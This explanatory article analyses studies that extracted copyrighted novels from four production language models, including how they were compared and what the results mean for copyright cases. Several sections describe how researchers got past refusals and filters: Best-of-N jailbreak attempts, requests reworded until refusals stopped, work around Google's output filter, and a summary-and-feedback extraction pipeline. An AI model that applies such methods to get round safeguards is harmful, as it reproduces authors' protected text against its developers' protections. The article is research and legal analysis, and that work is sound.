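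Prompt length can also greatly change the result. When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 800 tokens of *Beloved* instead of 50, coverage rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. The model had memorized most of the novel but needed a long prompt to reproduce it.

*Beloved* may have had poor results in the Stanford–Yale study because the production models started from only its first sentence. A model would then have to write about 600 correct words by itself before it had 800 tokens of real text to work from. Claude may therefore have memorized much more of *Beloved* than the 2.0% it reproduced. Starting it with several pages of the novel would test this.

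### Why the thirteen books can't stand for books in general

Llama 3.1 70B's coverage averages 49% across the thirteen books and exceeds 10% for twelve of them. Most of the 200 books in the Llama study have coverage below 2%. Only about 0.6% of the short passages the researchers drew at random from Books3 were extractable.

The Stanford–Yale researchers chose their books from a list that was itself partly hand-picked. Cooper and colleagues started with *The Great Gatsby* because Anthropic had used it in 2023 to demonstrate how much text Claude could take in at once. They added books by authors who were suing Meta, some popular novels and some academic books they liked. When they saw that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some very popular books, they added more bestsellers, including *1984*, *A Game of Thrones* and *The Da Vinci Code*.

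Averaging the Stanford–Yale results would therefore probably greatly overestimate how much of an ordinary book can be extracted. *The Duchess War*, which never got past Phase 1, is probably more like the typical book in Books3 than any of the other twelve books are.

The 100 random books in the Llama study are a better basis for an estimate, but still a rough one. If models had memorized one book in every 100 as heavily as the first Harry Potter novel, a random sample of 100 would miss all such books about 37% of the time. In a collection of 200,000, that would mean missing 2,000 books. The random sample did include one heavily memorized novel, Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, with coverage of 49.1%. The researchers consider the study's full set of 200 books too small for general claims.

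### How small percentages hide long passages

One percent of *A Game of Thrones* is 2,924 words, compared with 482 for *The Great Gatsby*. Grok's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3%, but that amounts to 3,749 words, or about a dozen paperback pages. The longest passage was 836 words, so the matches must fall into at least five passages.

Grok copied 3,749 words in that run, more than GPT-4.1 copied from the first Harry Potter novel, although GPT-4.1's recall was three times as high. That many words would be 7.8% of *The Great Gatsby*. Comparing books of different lengths therefore requires word counts as well as percentages.

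### Output that imitates a book without copying it

The four models wrote about 2.04 million words in the 45 runs, and about two thirds of them did not match the books. The unmatched text included repeated and misplaced passages, and often imitation that kept a book's characters, plot and themes but changed the wording.

Ahmed and colleagues give two examples from GPT-4.1's run on *A Game of Thrones*, in which at least 3,993 of the 4,219 generated words were unmatched. They picked two places in the output at random and searched the novel for phrases from the surrounding text to check that the model had not copied them.

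In the first example, a pale shape moves among trees and a tall, gaunt shadow comes out of them. The novel has the same sequence of events, and both versions compare the figure to bone. But the two printed extracts share no run of words longer than "A shadow emerged from the", which is far too short to count towards recall.

In the second, longer example, the young knight Ser Waymar faces the Others, the novel's inhuman enemies, while his companion Will watches helplessly. GPT-4.1 used Martin's names and situation to write its own version of the fight.

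A model could learn enough to imitate a novel from plot summaries, reviews and fan sites, so imitation is not evidence that it has memorized the text. Because of such imitation, a long output can look convincing to someone who half remembers the book but still score close to zero.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from two examples. Measuring how much of the output was imitation would require a method that compares events and characters as well as wording.

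## Whether the results can rank the four models

The study's results can't rank the four models by how much they memorized or by how well their safeguards worked. The amount of book text a model produced doesn't measure either one, and the four models didn't all face the same test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most text from the books and GPT-4.1 the least, but that doesn't show that Claude memorized the most or had the weakest protection, or that GPT-4.1 is the safest.

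### Why recall measures neither memorization nor protection

Recall depends on how much of a book a model has memorized, but also on whether the model refuses, what the company's filters block, how long the run lasts and how well the settings suit the model. A single percentage can't separate these factors. A model would score 4% if it had memorized 80% of a novel and output a twentieth of that, or if it had memorized 4% and output all of it.

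A model can reproduce much less text than it has memorized. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on five public-domain novels until it had memorized much of their text, then compared three ways of stopping it from reproducing them. They measured near-verbatim recall, as the Stanford–Yale study did, but on short continuations. Without any defence, recall averaged 26.3%. One defence examines the model's internal activity before it answers and substitutes a refusal if the request looks likely to lead to copying. This defence reduced recall to 2.9% without changing the model's parameters, so the model had still memorized the same text.

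Extraction shows the minimum a model has memorized, so a low score doesn't mean the model memorized little. GPT-4.1 scored 3.9% on the first Harry Potter novel but could have memorized the whole book. Ranking Claude above it would require evidence of what GPT-4.1 had not memorized, which the main runs don't provide.

The claim that Claude was the least protected doesn't specify who the protection is against. Claude was better protected in this test than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3 against a customer who makes one ordinary request, because extraction from those two models required no jailbreak.

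### How the test conditions differed

For all four models, the researchers used the same temperature, Phase 1 pass mark, scoring method and phrases for ending a run, but many other conditions differed.

| Condition | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in Phase 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Scored attempts per book in Phase 1 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
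| Limit on requests in Phase 2 | 600 (1,000 for *The Hobbit*) | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Maximum reply length | Chosen for this model | Chosen for this model | Chosen for this model | Chosen for this model |
| Other tuning | Changes to the requests until refusals stopped | Early trials | Search over penalties on one Harry Potter book | Early trials |
| Refusals in the main Phase 2 runs | None | All nine runs | None, but a filter returned empty replies | One run |

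It is hard to say which model these differences favoured overall. Claude had the highest limit on requests, but its replies were relatively short. Gemini had the most systematic tuning, but only on one book.

The models also wrote very different amounts of text, which affects the comparison between them. The totals below come from adding up the study's main runs.

| Model | Main runs | Words generated | Matched words | Match share of the output |
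|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 1,051,602 | 481,509 | 45.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 24,814 | 11,110 | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 207,849 | 80,582 | 38.8% |
| Grok 3 | 12 | 759,659 | 90,392 | 11.9% |

Claude produced 43 times as many matched words as GPT-4.1, but it also wrote 42 times as much text. The share of output that matched is therefore almost the same for both models, and ranking by that share moves Grok from second place to last.

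Match share isn't a fair basis for a ranking either, because it favors models that stop early. Outputs tend to drift away from the book later in a run. Comparing only the first 2,000 words of each run that is long enough would remove this advantage. The researchers could do that with their existing outputs, but readers can't do it from the published totals, which don't show where in each output the matches fall.

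### Why one run per book is not enough

The researchers mostly reported the run that yielded the most text. This makes sense in a study of whether extraction is possible, because one success proves that it is. But it biases comparisons between models, because the best of several tries is usually better than a typical one, and some models were given more tries than others.

On the first Harry Potter book, for example, Gemini's recall was five percentage points higher than Grok's, but Gemini's figure was the best result from nine combinations of penalties. If all nine were equally effective and the standard deviation between runs were 3.4 points, the best of the nine would beat a single run on an equally extractable model by five points on average. Grok's result may also have benefited from selection, but nobody can tell by how much.

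A single run doesn't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated it, and GPT-4.1's refusals varied even at a temperature of zero. For Gemini, the researchers plotted the mean and standard deviation of nine runs on each book, but each run used a different combination of penalties, so the spread reflects both the settings and chance. Measuring chance alone would require repeating runs with the same combination.

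Random variation is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between Claude and GPT-4.1 on Harry Potter, or for Claude having the most matched words on all twelve books. But testing more books does not remove a bias that affects every book. If the procedure suited Claude better than the other models, Claude could come first on all twelve for that reason.

### When success rates can be compared

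Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the models. They do not claim that Claude generally memorizes more than the other three, or that any of the four is more resistant to extraction than another. They say their results describe particular runs under particular conditions, and they think a ranking would require a much larger and better controlled study.

Their position draws on *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which is about testing AI systems with jailbreaks and similar attacks. Cooper is a joint lead author of both papers, so the agreement between them is not independent support for the position.

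It begins with a distinction between describing results and evaluating systems. If one jailbreak succeeds on 65% of test requests and another on 40%, the first did better in that test. Whether it is a better jailbreak is a further claim, about requests and conditions beyond the test. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make such a comparison meaningful:

- The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. A medical trial could not show that a new treatment is better by comparing its two-year survival rate with the three-year rate for the old one.
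- Each rate must measure its quantity accurately. If the scoring makes different mistakes on different systems, equal systems can get unequal scores.

They found a published comparison that failed the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. But the first method had 392 replies per request from which to pick a success, while the second had only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent replies is:

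1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending requests without a jailbreak to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat and sampling 50 replies to each. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%. The studies used different scoring systems, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of a jailbreak's apparent success can come from trying many times.

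For the second condition, they give an example of two systems that each truly fail half the time. A scoring program that is 80% accurate on both could still report failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other if its errors tend to be false alarms on the first and missed failures on the second.

The Stanford–Yale results don't support a ranking of the four models. In Phase 1, a pass by Claude or GPT-4.1 means at least one success in up to 10,000 attempts, whereas a pass by Gemini or Grok means success on a single attempt. Nobody has checked whether the Phase 2 scoring undercounts copied text more for some models than for others.

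*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) discusses the same distinction and examines how choices such as the number of attempts change a single benchmark's conclusions.

### Which differences hold up

The results are still informative, even though ranking the models calls for caution. Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for tests that serve as an "existence proof" by showing that a system can do something undesirable. The Stanford–Yale study is such a test, and several of the differences it reports between models are still accurate descriptions of what happened.

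The models did differ in whether they followed the plain instruction in Phase 1 and in how often they refused in Phase 2. These differences suggest where each company's safeguards failed.

The results support a limited comparison of memorization. Claude reproduced 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby*, so another model could have memorized at most 2.5 percentage points more. The same reasoning applies to the other three books that Claude reproduced almost whole. Claude is therefore at or near the top for all four books, although any of the other models could match it.

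Whether Gemini or Grok ranks higher depends on the book. Grok produced more matched words on seven of the twelve books, Gemini produced more on four, and neither produced any on *The Da Vinci Code*. Gemini's lead on the first Harry Potter novel, the best-known result, therefore does not hold for most of the other books.

### A study that put GPT-4.1 ahead of Gemini

*RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, used a different method to test three of the same models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Grok 3. It also tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3. The researchers tried to extract passages from 35 books: 15 in the public domain, 15 bestsellers in copyright and five published too recently to be in the training data. Six of the books are also in the Stanford–Yale study.

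Their procedure gives the model much more help. A separate program splits each book into short episodes and summarizes them. The model under test receives the summary, a list of characters and the exact first sentence of an episode, and tries to reproduce the rest. If it refuses, the program tries a jailbreak. Another model then compares the attempt with the original and describes what is missing or wrong, without quoting the book. The model under test then tries again, up to five times.

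The researchers scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. The score is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Any two passages of English share some words in order, so a score of 0.47 does not mean the model reproduced 47% of a book. In the *CopyShield* experiment, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.161 on five novels before its extra training, even though it reproduced none of the test passages exactly.

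Duarte and colleagues also tested simpler methods, so their results show how the order of the models changes with the method. These are the scores for the public-domain books:

| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to continue a passage from its opening words | 0.051 | 0.275 | 0.042 |
| Request with a summary | 0.288 | 0.534 | 0.119 |
| Summary, with a jailbreak after refusals | 0.592 | 0.568 | 0.192 |
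| Full procedure, with feedback | 0.819 | 0.652 | 0.255 |

With the simplest method, GPT-4.1 scored more than five times as high as Claude. With the jailbreak, their scores differed by 0.024, less than the statistical uncertainty in either score. With the full procedure, Claude scored clearly higher. The models and books were the same throughout, so a ranking based on any one row would reflect the method as much as the models.

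The full procedure gave the same order for the copyrighted books, with Claude at 0.624, GPT-4.1 at 0.468 and Gemini at 0.212. The Stanford–Yale study also put Claude first, but it ranked Gemini above GPT-4.1.

Differences in design between the two studies probably explain much of the reversal. Duarte and colleagues requested each episode separately, so when GPT-4.1 refused, they lost only one episode instead of the rest of the book. They attribute Gemini's low scores partly to filters outside the model, which can block text after the model has written it. The Stanford–Yale researchers adjusted their requests and settings to reduce the effect of Google's filter.

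The Carnegie Mellon results also strengthen the case that GPT-4.1's 3.9% recall for the first Harry Potter novel greatly understates how much of the book it had memorized. The full procedure extracted more than 2,000 40-token passages from GPT-4.1, allowing up to five wrong tokens in each. If the passages don't overlap, they cover about 70–75% of the novel. This percentage isn't comparable with near-verbatim recall, because the passages are short and the prompts contained summaries. But the summaries probably explain little of the extraction, since the same procedure extracted at most one passage per model from any of the five books too new to have been in the training data.

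Even which models comply with a plain request depends on the test. When Duarte and colleagues asked the models to continue passages from their opening words, Claude refused 96.2% of the requests, Gemini 85.2% and GPT-4.1 only 2.9%. In the Stanford–Yale study, Gemini complied and GPT-4.1 did not. The two studies worded their requests differently and used different parts of the books, which may explain the disagreement. A model can also comply without reproducing the text. GPT-4.1 answered nearly all of Duarte and colleagues' requests but scored only 0.179 on the copyrighted books, barely above the level that unmemorized text can reach.

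The Carnegie Mellon study is better controlled than the Stanford–Yale study because every model went through the same procedure on the same books, but it still does not settle the ranking. Its jailbreak was adapted from one designed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may have worked better on that model, although it overcame more than 75% of refusals on every model. In a check on *The Hobbit*, the program that detected refusals also misjudged six of 180 replies from Claude and none from the five other models. Those errors were too few to matter much here, but Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this kind of uneven scoring.

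### Later models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar whole-book test of these four models' successors. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that further training can make a model output memorized book text that it otherwise would not output. Cooper accepts this general point but disputes the paper's percentages.

Even a sound ranking of the four models would be a poor guide to the companies' current products. A newer model may have different training data, refusal training and filters, and any of these could change its rank.

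### What a fair comparison would require

A comparison that could support a ranking would have to begin by choosing what to rank. Memorization and protection need separate experiments.

To compare memorization, researchers would need to bypass the safeguards altogether. If they had access to each model's token probabilities, they could run the test that Cooper and colleagues ran on Llama, using the same passages for all four models. Outsiders can't do this with most production models, but the companies could run the test themselves or let an independent expert do it.

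Outside researchers can test how well a model is protected against book extraction, but only against a defined type of user. One test might allow a single plain request per book, and another might allow a determined user a fixed number of jailbreak attempts and requests to continue. Every model would go through both tests. The researchers would spend the same effort tuning their extraction method for each model, and would leave the books they used for tuning out of the final test.

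Ranking the models would also require deciding what counts as equal effort, and that choice could change the ranking. The average main run cost about $107 on Claude but less than $1 on Gemini. Giving each model the same dollar budget would allow far more attempts on Gemini than on Claude, while giving each the same number of requests would ignore that difference in cost.

To rank the models, a study should test a random sample of books as well as famous titles, and use recent novels by the same authors as controls. Each run should start from the same places in a book and continue to the same output length, unless the model refuses. People should check a sample of each model's outputs by hand to see whether the scoring misses more copied text from one model than another.

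The researchers should repeat every run and report all the results, not just the best. If recall on a book varies between runs with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, five runs on each of two models would leave a standard error of about 6.3 points in the difference between their averages, so a five-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. Twenty runs on each would reduce the standard error to about 3.2 points.

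Such a study would be expensive but possible. Testing twenty books with five runs per book and two kinds of user would take 200 runs per model. At the average cost of the Stanford–Yale runs on Claude, those runs would cost about $21,400 per model, though runs limited to a single request would cost much less.

*CopyShield* is a small-scale example of such control. Alshehyari and colleagues tested each defence with the same memorized novels, the same 200 test passages, the same output length and the same scoring. Their results also show that a controlled ranking on one model may not hold for another. One defence almost eliminated copying by Llama 3.1 8B but made 58% of the model's answers to ordinary factual questions repetitive or otherwise degenerate, compared with only 10–14% for Mistral 7B. A company choosing between defences would therefore need to test them on its own model.

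## What the differences between the models mean for copyright cases

A court can decide whether one company infringed the copyright in one book without ranking the four models. A single run on that company's model can be evidence even if it shows nothing about the other three. The Stanford–Yale results bear on whether a model's output infringes copyright and whether the model itself contains a copy of the book. If it does, the company could be liable even if no customer ever sees the text.

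### Infringement and fair use

In US law, only the copyright owner may reproduce a work or authorize others to do so. An inexact copy can still infringe if a court finds it substantially similar to the original, and copying part of a work is enough if the part is more than trivial. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 9,070-word passage from Harry Potter clearly meets that standard, but it is harder to say whether GPT-4.1's loose imitation of *A Game of Thrones* does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost whole, but only the two still in copyright could support a claim in the United States.

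A company that has copied a work can still argue fair use. The court then weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the company took and the effect on the market for the original. A transformative use, one that gives the material a new purpose or meaning, is more likely to be fair. AI companies argue that training is transformative because a model learns from books to write new text. Extraction weakens that argument because a model that outputs a novel word for word has not transformed it.

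### What courts decided in 2025

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce legally significant amounts of their books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that Anthropic's pirated copies of books infringed copyright. The case ended in a settlement. *Training on Trial* (2026), a law journal article, describes it as one of the largest in US copyright history.

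In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta and did not treat the pirated source of the books as decisive. He took seriously market dilution, in which a flood of AI-generated books reduces demand for human authors' work, but found too little evidence of it in that case. According to *LLM / Copyright*, a running summary of AI lawsuits, the authors still claim that Meta distributed their books when it used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually also upload parts of it. The next major hearing is set for 25 February 2027.

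The Stanford–Yale tests began about two months after these rulings and would not have supplied the missing evidence. None of the thirteen books is by a named plaintiff in either case, and a result for *1984* proves nothing about another author's novel. In an example from the *Kadrey* case, Lemley and Cooper tried to extract Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on it. They used the method that had recovered the first Harry Potter book. The model named some of Kadrey's characters without prompting but reproduced none of the text.

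A German court reached a different result in a case with evidence of copied output. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that both the outputs and the lyrics memorized in the model were infringing copies. OpenAI appealed, and Lemley and Cooper list the appeal as pending in 2026. If the court's reasoning survives, it would fit the results for Gemini and Grok 3 most closely, because those models also reproduced text in response to plain requests.

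An English court decided the other way in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. That case involved a different kind of model and different evidence, so the two rulings don't directly conflict.

No US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. US courts have mostly rejected the broader claim that training alone makes a model an infringing adaptation of its training data.

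### When a model contains a copy

Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will find a copy of a book in a model only if someone can extract the book with relatively little effort. They start from the Copyright Act, which defines a copy as a physical object that holds a work in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. The storage format doesn't matter, so a compressed music file is a copy of a song even though nobody can recognize the song by looking at the file's ones and zeros.

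A system that can produce a text doesn't necessarily contain it. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet*, but only if the user types the whole play, so nobody would say that Word contains it. The less of a work the user has to supply, the stronger the case that the system already contains it.

Language models fall between these examples, and Lemley and Cooper expect the answer to vary by book. Llama 3.1 70B generates the first Harry Potter novel from a short opening and produces the same text each time, so they think a court would probably find a copy in that model. It would find no copy of *Sandman Slim*, which the model did not reproduce at all.

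Copyright cases are hardest when a model produces a book's text only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Suppose a model produces a passage from a novel once in 1,000 tries. Some argue that if the passage counts as stored in the model, then so should the other 999 replies and every other text the model could write, which outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. They therefore lean towards saying that the model contains the ingredients of the passage but no copy of it.

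They also give a reason to doubt this. The memorized passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each other reply has a probability of one in 100 million, so the passage is far from just another possible output. In some cases, software that searches for the most probable text can find a one-in-1,000 passage on every run.

Lemley and Cooper's clearest example is the Harry Potter novel, for which they put the chance of a correct 50-token continuation above 95% throughout. The Llama study's figures are much lower, with only 43.3% of the book in passages that have a chance of at least 50%. The researchers could reliably extract the whole novel because they used a kind of search that customers of a production model usually can't run. How easy a book is to extract therefore depends on the tools as well as the model.

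Lemley and Cooper disclose that Lemley formerly represented the defendants in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026. They call their conclusion tentative and would prefer a law that considered only outputs.

Others take positions on either side of Lemley and Cooper's. The US Copyright Office has said that anything in a model's parameters is a fixed copy, which would make the effort needed to extract it irrelevant. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that models should be judged by the harm their outputs cause. Lemley and Cooper sympathize with that as policy but doubt that it is current US law, since courts have applied copyright even to unpublished letters.

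### The four models under this test

Lemley and Cooper cite the Stanford–Yale study several times but don't work through the four models. For the first Harry Potter novel, their test would probably give these answers:

| Model | What extraction took | Recall | Does the model contain a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A plain request and about $2, after much more expensive tuning | 74.0%, or 76.8% in the paper's main text | Probably, of most of the book |
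| Grok 3 | A plain request and a listed cost of about $8 | 69.0%, or 70.3% in the main text | Probably, of most of the book |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 jailbreak attempts and about $120 | 92.3%, or 95.8% in the main text | Probably, though Anthropic could point to the jailbreak |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 jailbreak attempts for part of one chapter | 3.9%, or 4.0% in the main text | Arguably, of part of the first chapter |

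The cases against Google and xAI look simplest because the researchers supplied only an opening and asked for more. Google could answer that the researchers also had to find suitable settings and work around a filter. Lemley and Cooper don't say whether a court should count the effort of discovering a method or only the effort of repeating it. For Gemini, that choice changes the cost from about $171 to about $2. Neither company's model produced any matching text from *The Da Vinci Code*, so the study provides no evidence that either model contains a copy of that novel.

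The repeated attempts on Claude and GPT-4.1 in the Stanford–Yale study were mainly meant to get past the models' refusals. In Lemley and Cooper's hard cases, by contrast, someone repeats a request because the model usually writes something else. Once Claude had continued the opening of *1984*, it reproduced nearly the whole novel in one run. GPT-4.1 wrote long matching passages within 31 requests once it had continued the opening of Harry Potter. The 5,179 attempts on GPT-4.1 therefore don't measure how weakly it had memorized the text, and OpenAI could not safely rely on them to show that the model contains no copy.

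Safeguards could still help a company at the next stage. Courts excuse trivial copying, and they sometimes judge what is trivial partly by how easily people can notice the copy. For example, a film may briefly show a whole painting out of focus in the background without infringing. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might likewise excuse a copy that safeguards make very hard to reach. This argument would help OpenAI most and xAI least. But no court has yet applied it to a model, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study showing that arguments about trivial copying usually fail.

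A copy of a book inside a model could infringe copyright even if it never appeared in an output, and each duplicate of the model would be another copy. Plaintiffs have asked courts to award damages and to order the destruction of models. Removing one book from a trained model is very difficult and may impair the model's other abilities. A company could still argue that the copy in the model is fair use, for much the same reasons that it would argue training is.

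### How effort and cost affect claims about outputs

A 6,658-word passage of Harry Potter is the same text whether extracting it took one request or 258. The effort matters more in deciding who is responsible for the output. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorized text is already in the model before anyone asks for it. They therefore reject the common view that a model is a neutral tool and that users who extract the text bear most or all of the blame.

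Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did not comply with the plain request, have a stronger argument for blaming users than Google and xAI do. Ahmed and colleagues point out that perfect safeguards may be impossible, so reasonable effort might be a fair standard. But a company can't meet that standard just by showing that someone used a jailbreak. The study's jailbreak, Best-of-N, was a simple, published method, and it worked so quickly that the researchers did not try anything more sophisticated.

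The cost of extracting a book matters mainly to the fair use factor on market harm. Someone who wants to read Harry Potter won't pay $120 for a copy that lacks thousands of its words. Gemini's $2 run cost less than most new paperbacks, but it left out about a quarter of the novel. None of the four runs is therefore good evidence of lost book sales, although an author could claim other kinds of harm, such as lost licence fees.

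### The OpenAI litigation

Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, is hearing claims by book authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Stanford–Yale study helps these plaintiffs less than it would help someone suing Anthropic or Google, because OpenAI's model, GPT-4.1, reproduced the least text. George R.R. Martin was among the authors who sued OpenAI in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reproduced at most 226 words of his *A Game of Thrones*.

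OpenAI has tried to keep copied output out of the copyright case that authors brought against it. The company objected when they argued that ChatGPT outputs verbatim parts of their books, calling this an additional theory of infringement (Weld, 2025, *OpenAI Says Copyright Case Isn't About AI Outputs*). In 2025 the court declined to dismiss claims that some outputs were substantially similar to the authors' works.

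The authors' main argument against OpenAI and Microsoft doesn't depend on extraction. In a September 2026 brief published by the Authors Guild (2026), they argue that the companies copied their books when downloading them and again when training models. *US copyright owners seek fresh take on transformative fair use* (Whitford, 2026) reports that copyright owners hope to win the first federal ruling that training a generative model is not transformative.

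On 1 September 2026, the US Justice Department supported OpenAI's position that training is fair use. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the government wants courts to judge training separately from outputs. Lee (2025), in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, also treats training as fair use but would assess outputs one use at a time. Under either approach, a company could win on training and still face a claim if its model outputs a long passage from a novel.

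In October, two outside briefs set out opposing views of fair use. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) formally supports neither side. Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, argues that courts should judge whether training is transformative by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". Sag considers copying fair if it doesn't pass an author's expression on to a new audience, unless it causes significant market harm.

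That standard would favour OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT very rarely reproduces the plaintiffs' books in ordinary use, and would give little weight to a run that took thousands of jailbreak attempts. The Gemini and Grok runs are closer to realistic use, but few customers would choose special settings and then ask for the next page dozens or hundreds of times. Authors could reply that a customer who obtains most of a novel has received an infringing copy, even if such customers are rare.

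The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, filed its brief in support of the plaintiffs. It argues that training is not transformative, and that even a transformative use can be unfair. The two briefs also disagree about these points:

- **Licensing:** The Alliance argues that a strong market for AI training licences already exists, and its sources include deals between *The New York Times* and Amazon and between the Associated Press and OpenAI. Sag argues that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible.
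- **Pirated books:** The Alliance wants knowing use of pirated copies to weigh heavily against fair use. Sag would consider it only as part of the effect on the market.
- **Earlier rulings:** Sag presents *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as applications of principles that courts have followed for two decades. The Alliance argues that OpenAI is wrong to rely on them.

Neither brief lists the Stanford–Yale study among its authorities. Sag cites the Llama study in the section on realistic conditions, while the Alliance cites no extraction research. The Alliance's argument that training itself requires a licence would apply even to a model that had memorized nothing.

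### Which extraction evidence a court could rely on

In September 2026, Cooper warned that current and prospective plaintiffs planned to rely on weak extraction evidence. They had asked about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the fine-tuning study with the loose coverage score. Cooper wants extraction studies to use matches long enough to rule out coincidence, test the method on books the model can't have seen, and report costs.

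The Stanford–Yale study's 100-word minimum comfortably meets the first condition. The study only partly meets the second, because its one unseen novel never reached Phase 2. It reports costs, but several of the figures are unreliable.

Cooper also distinguishes extraction from market substitution, which occurs when people use a copy instead of buying the original. The *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* method produces scattered fragments, and a user needs the original book to write the prompts and put the fragments in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o part of that study cost $11,500 to $14,400 for 81 books, or roughly $140 to $180 per book. That is not much more than Claude's $120 Harry Potter run, which needed only the book's opening and produced a mostly readable novel. Cost alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a copy could replace a book. A court would also need to know how complete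 and readable the copy is, and how much of the original the user must already have.

Cooper notes that a growing share of research in this field comes from people with a personal stake in the lawsuits and calls on researchers to disclose their funding and conflicts of interest.
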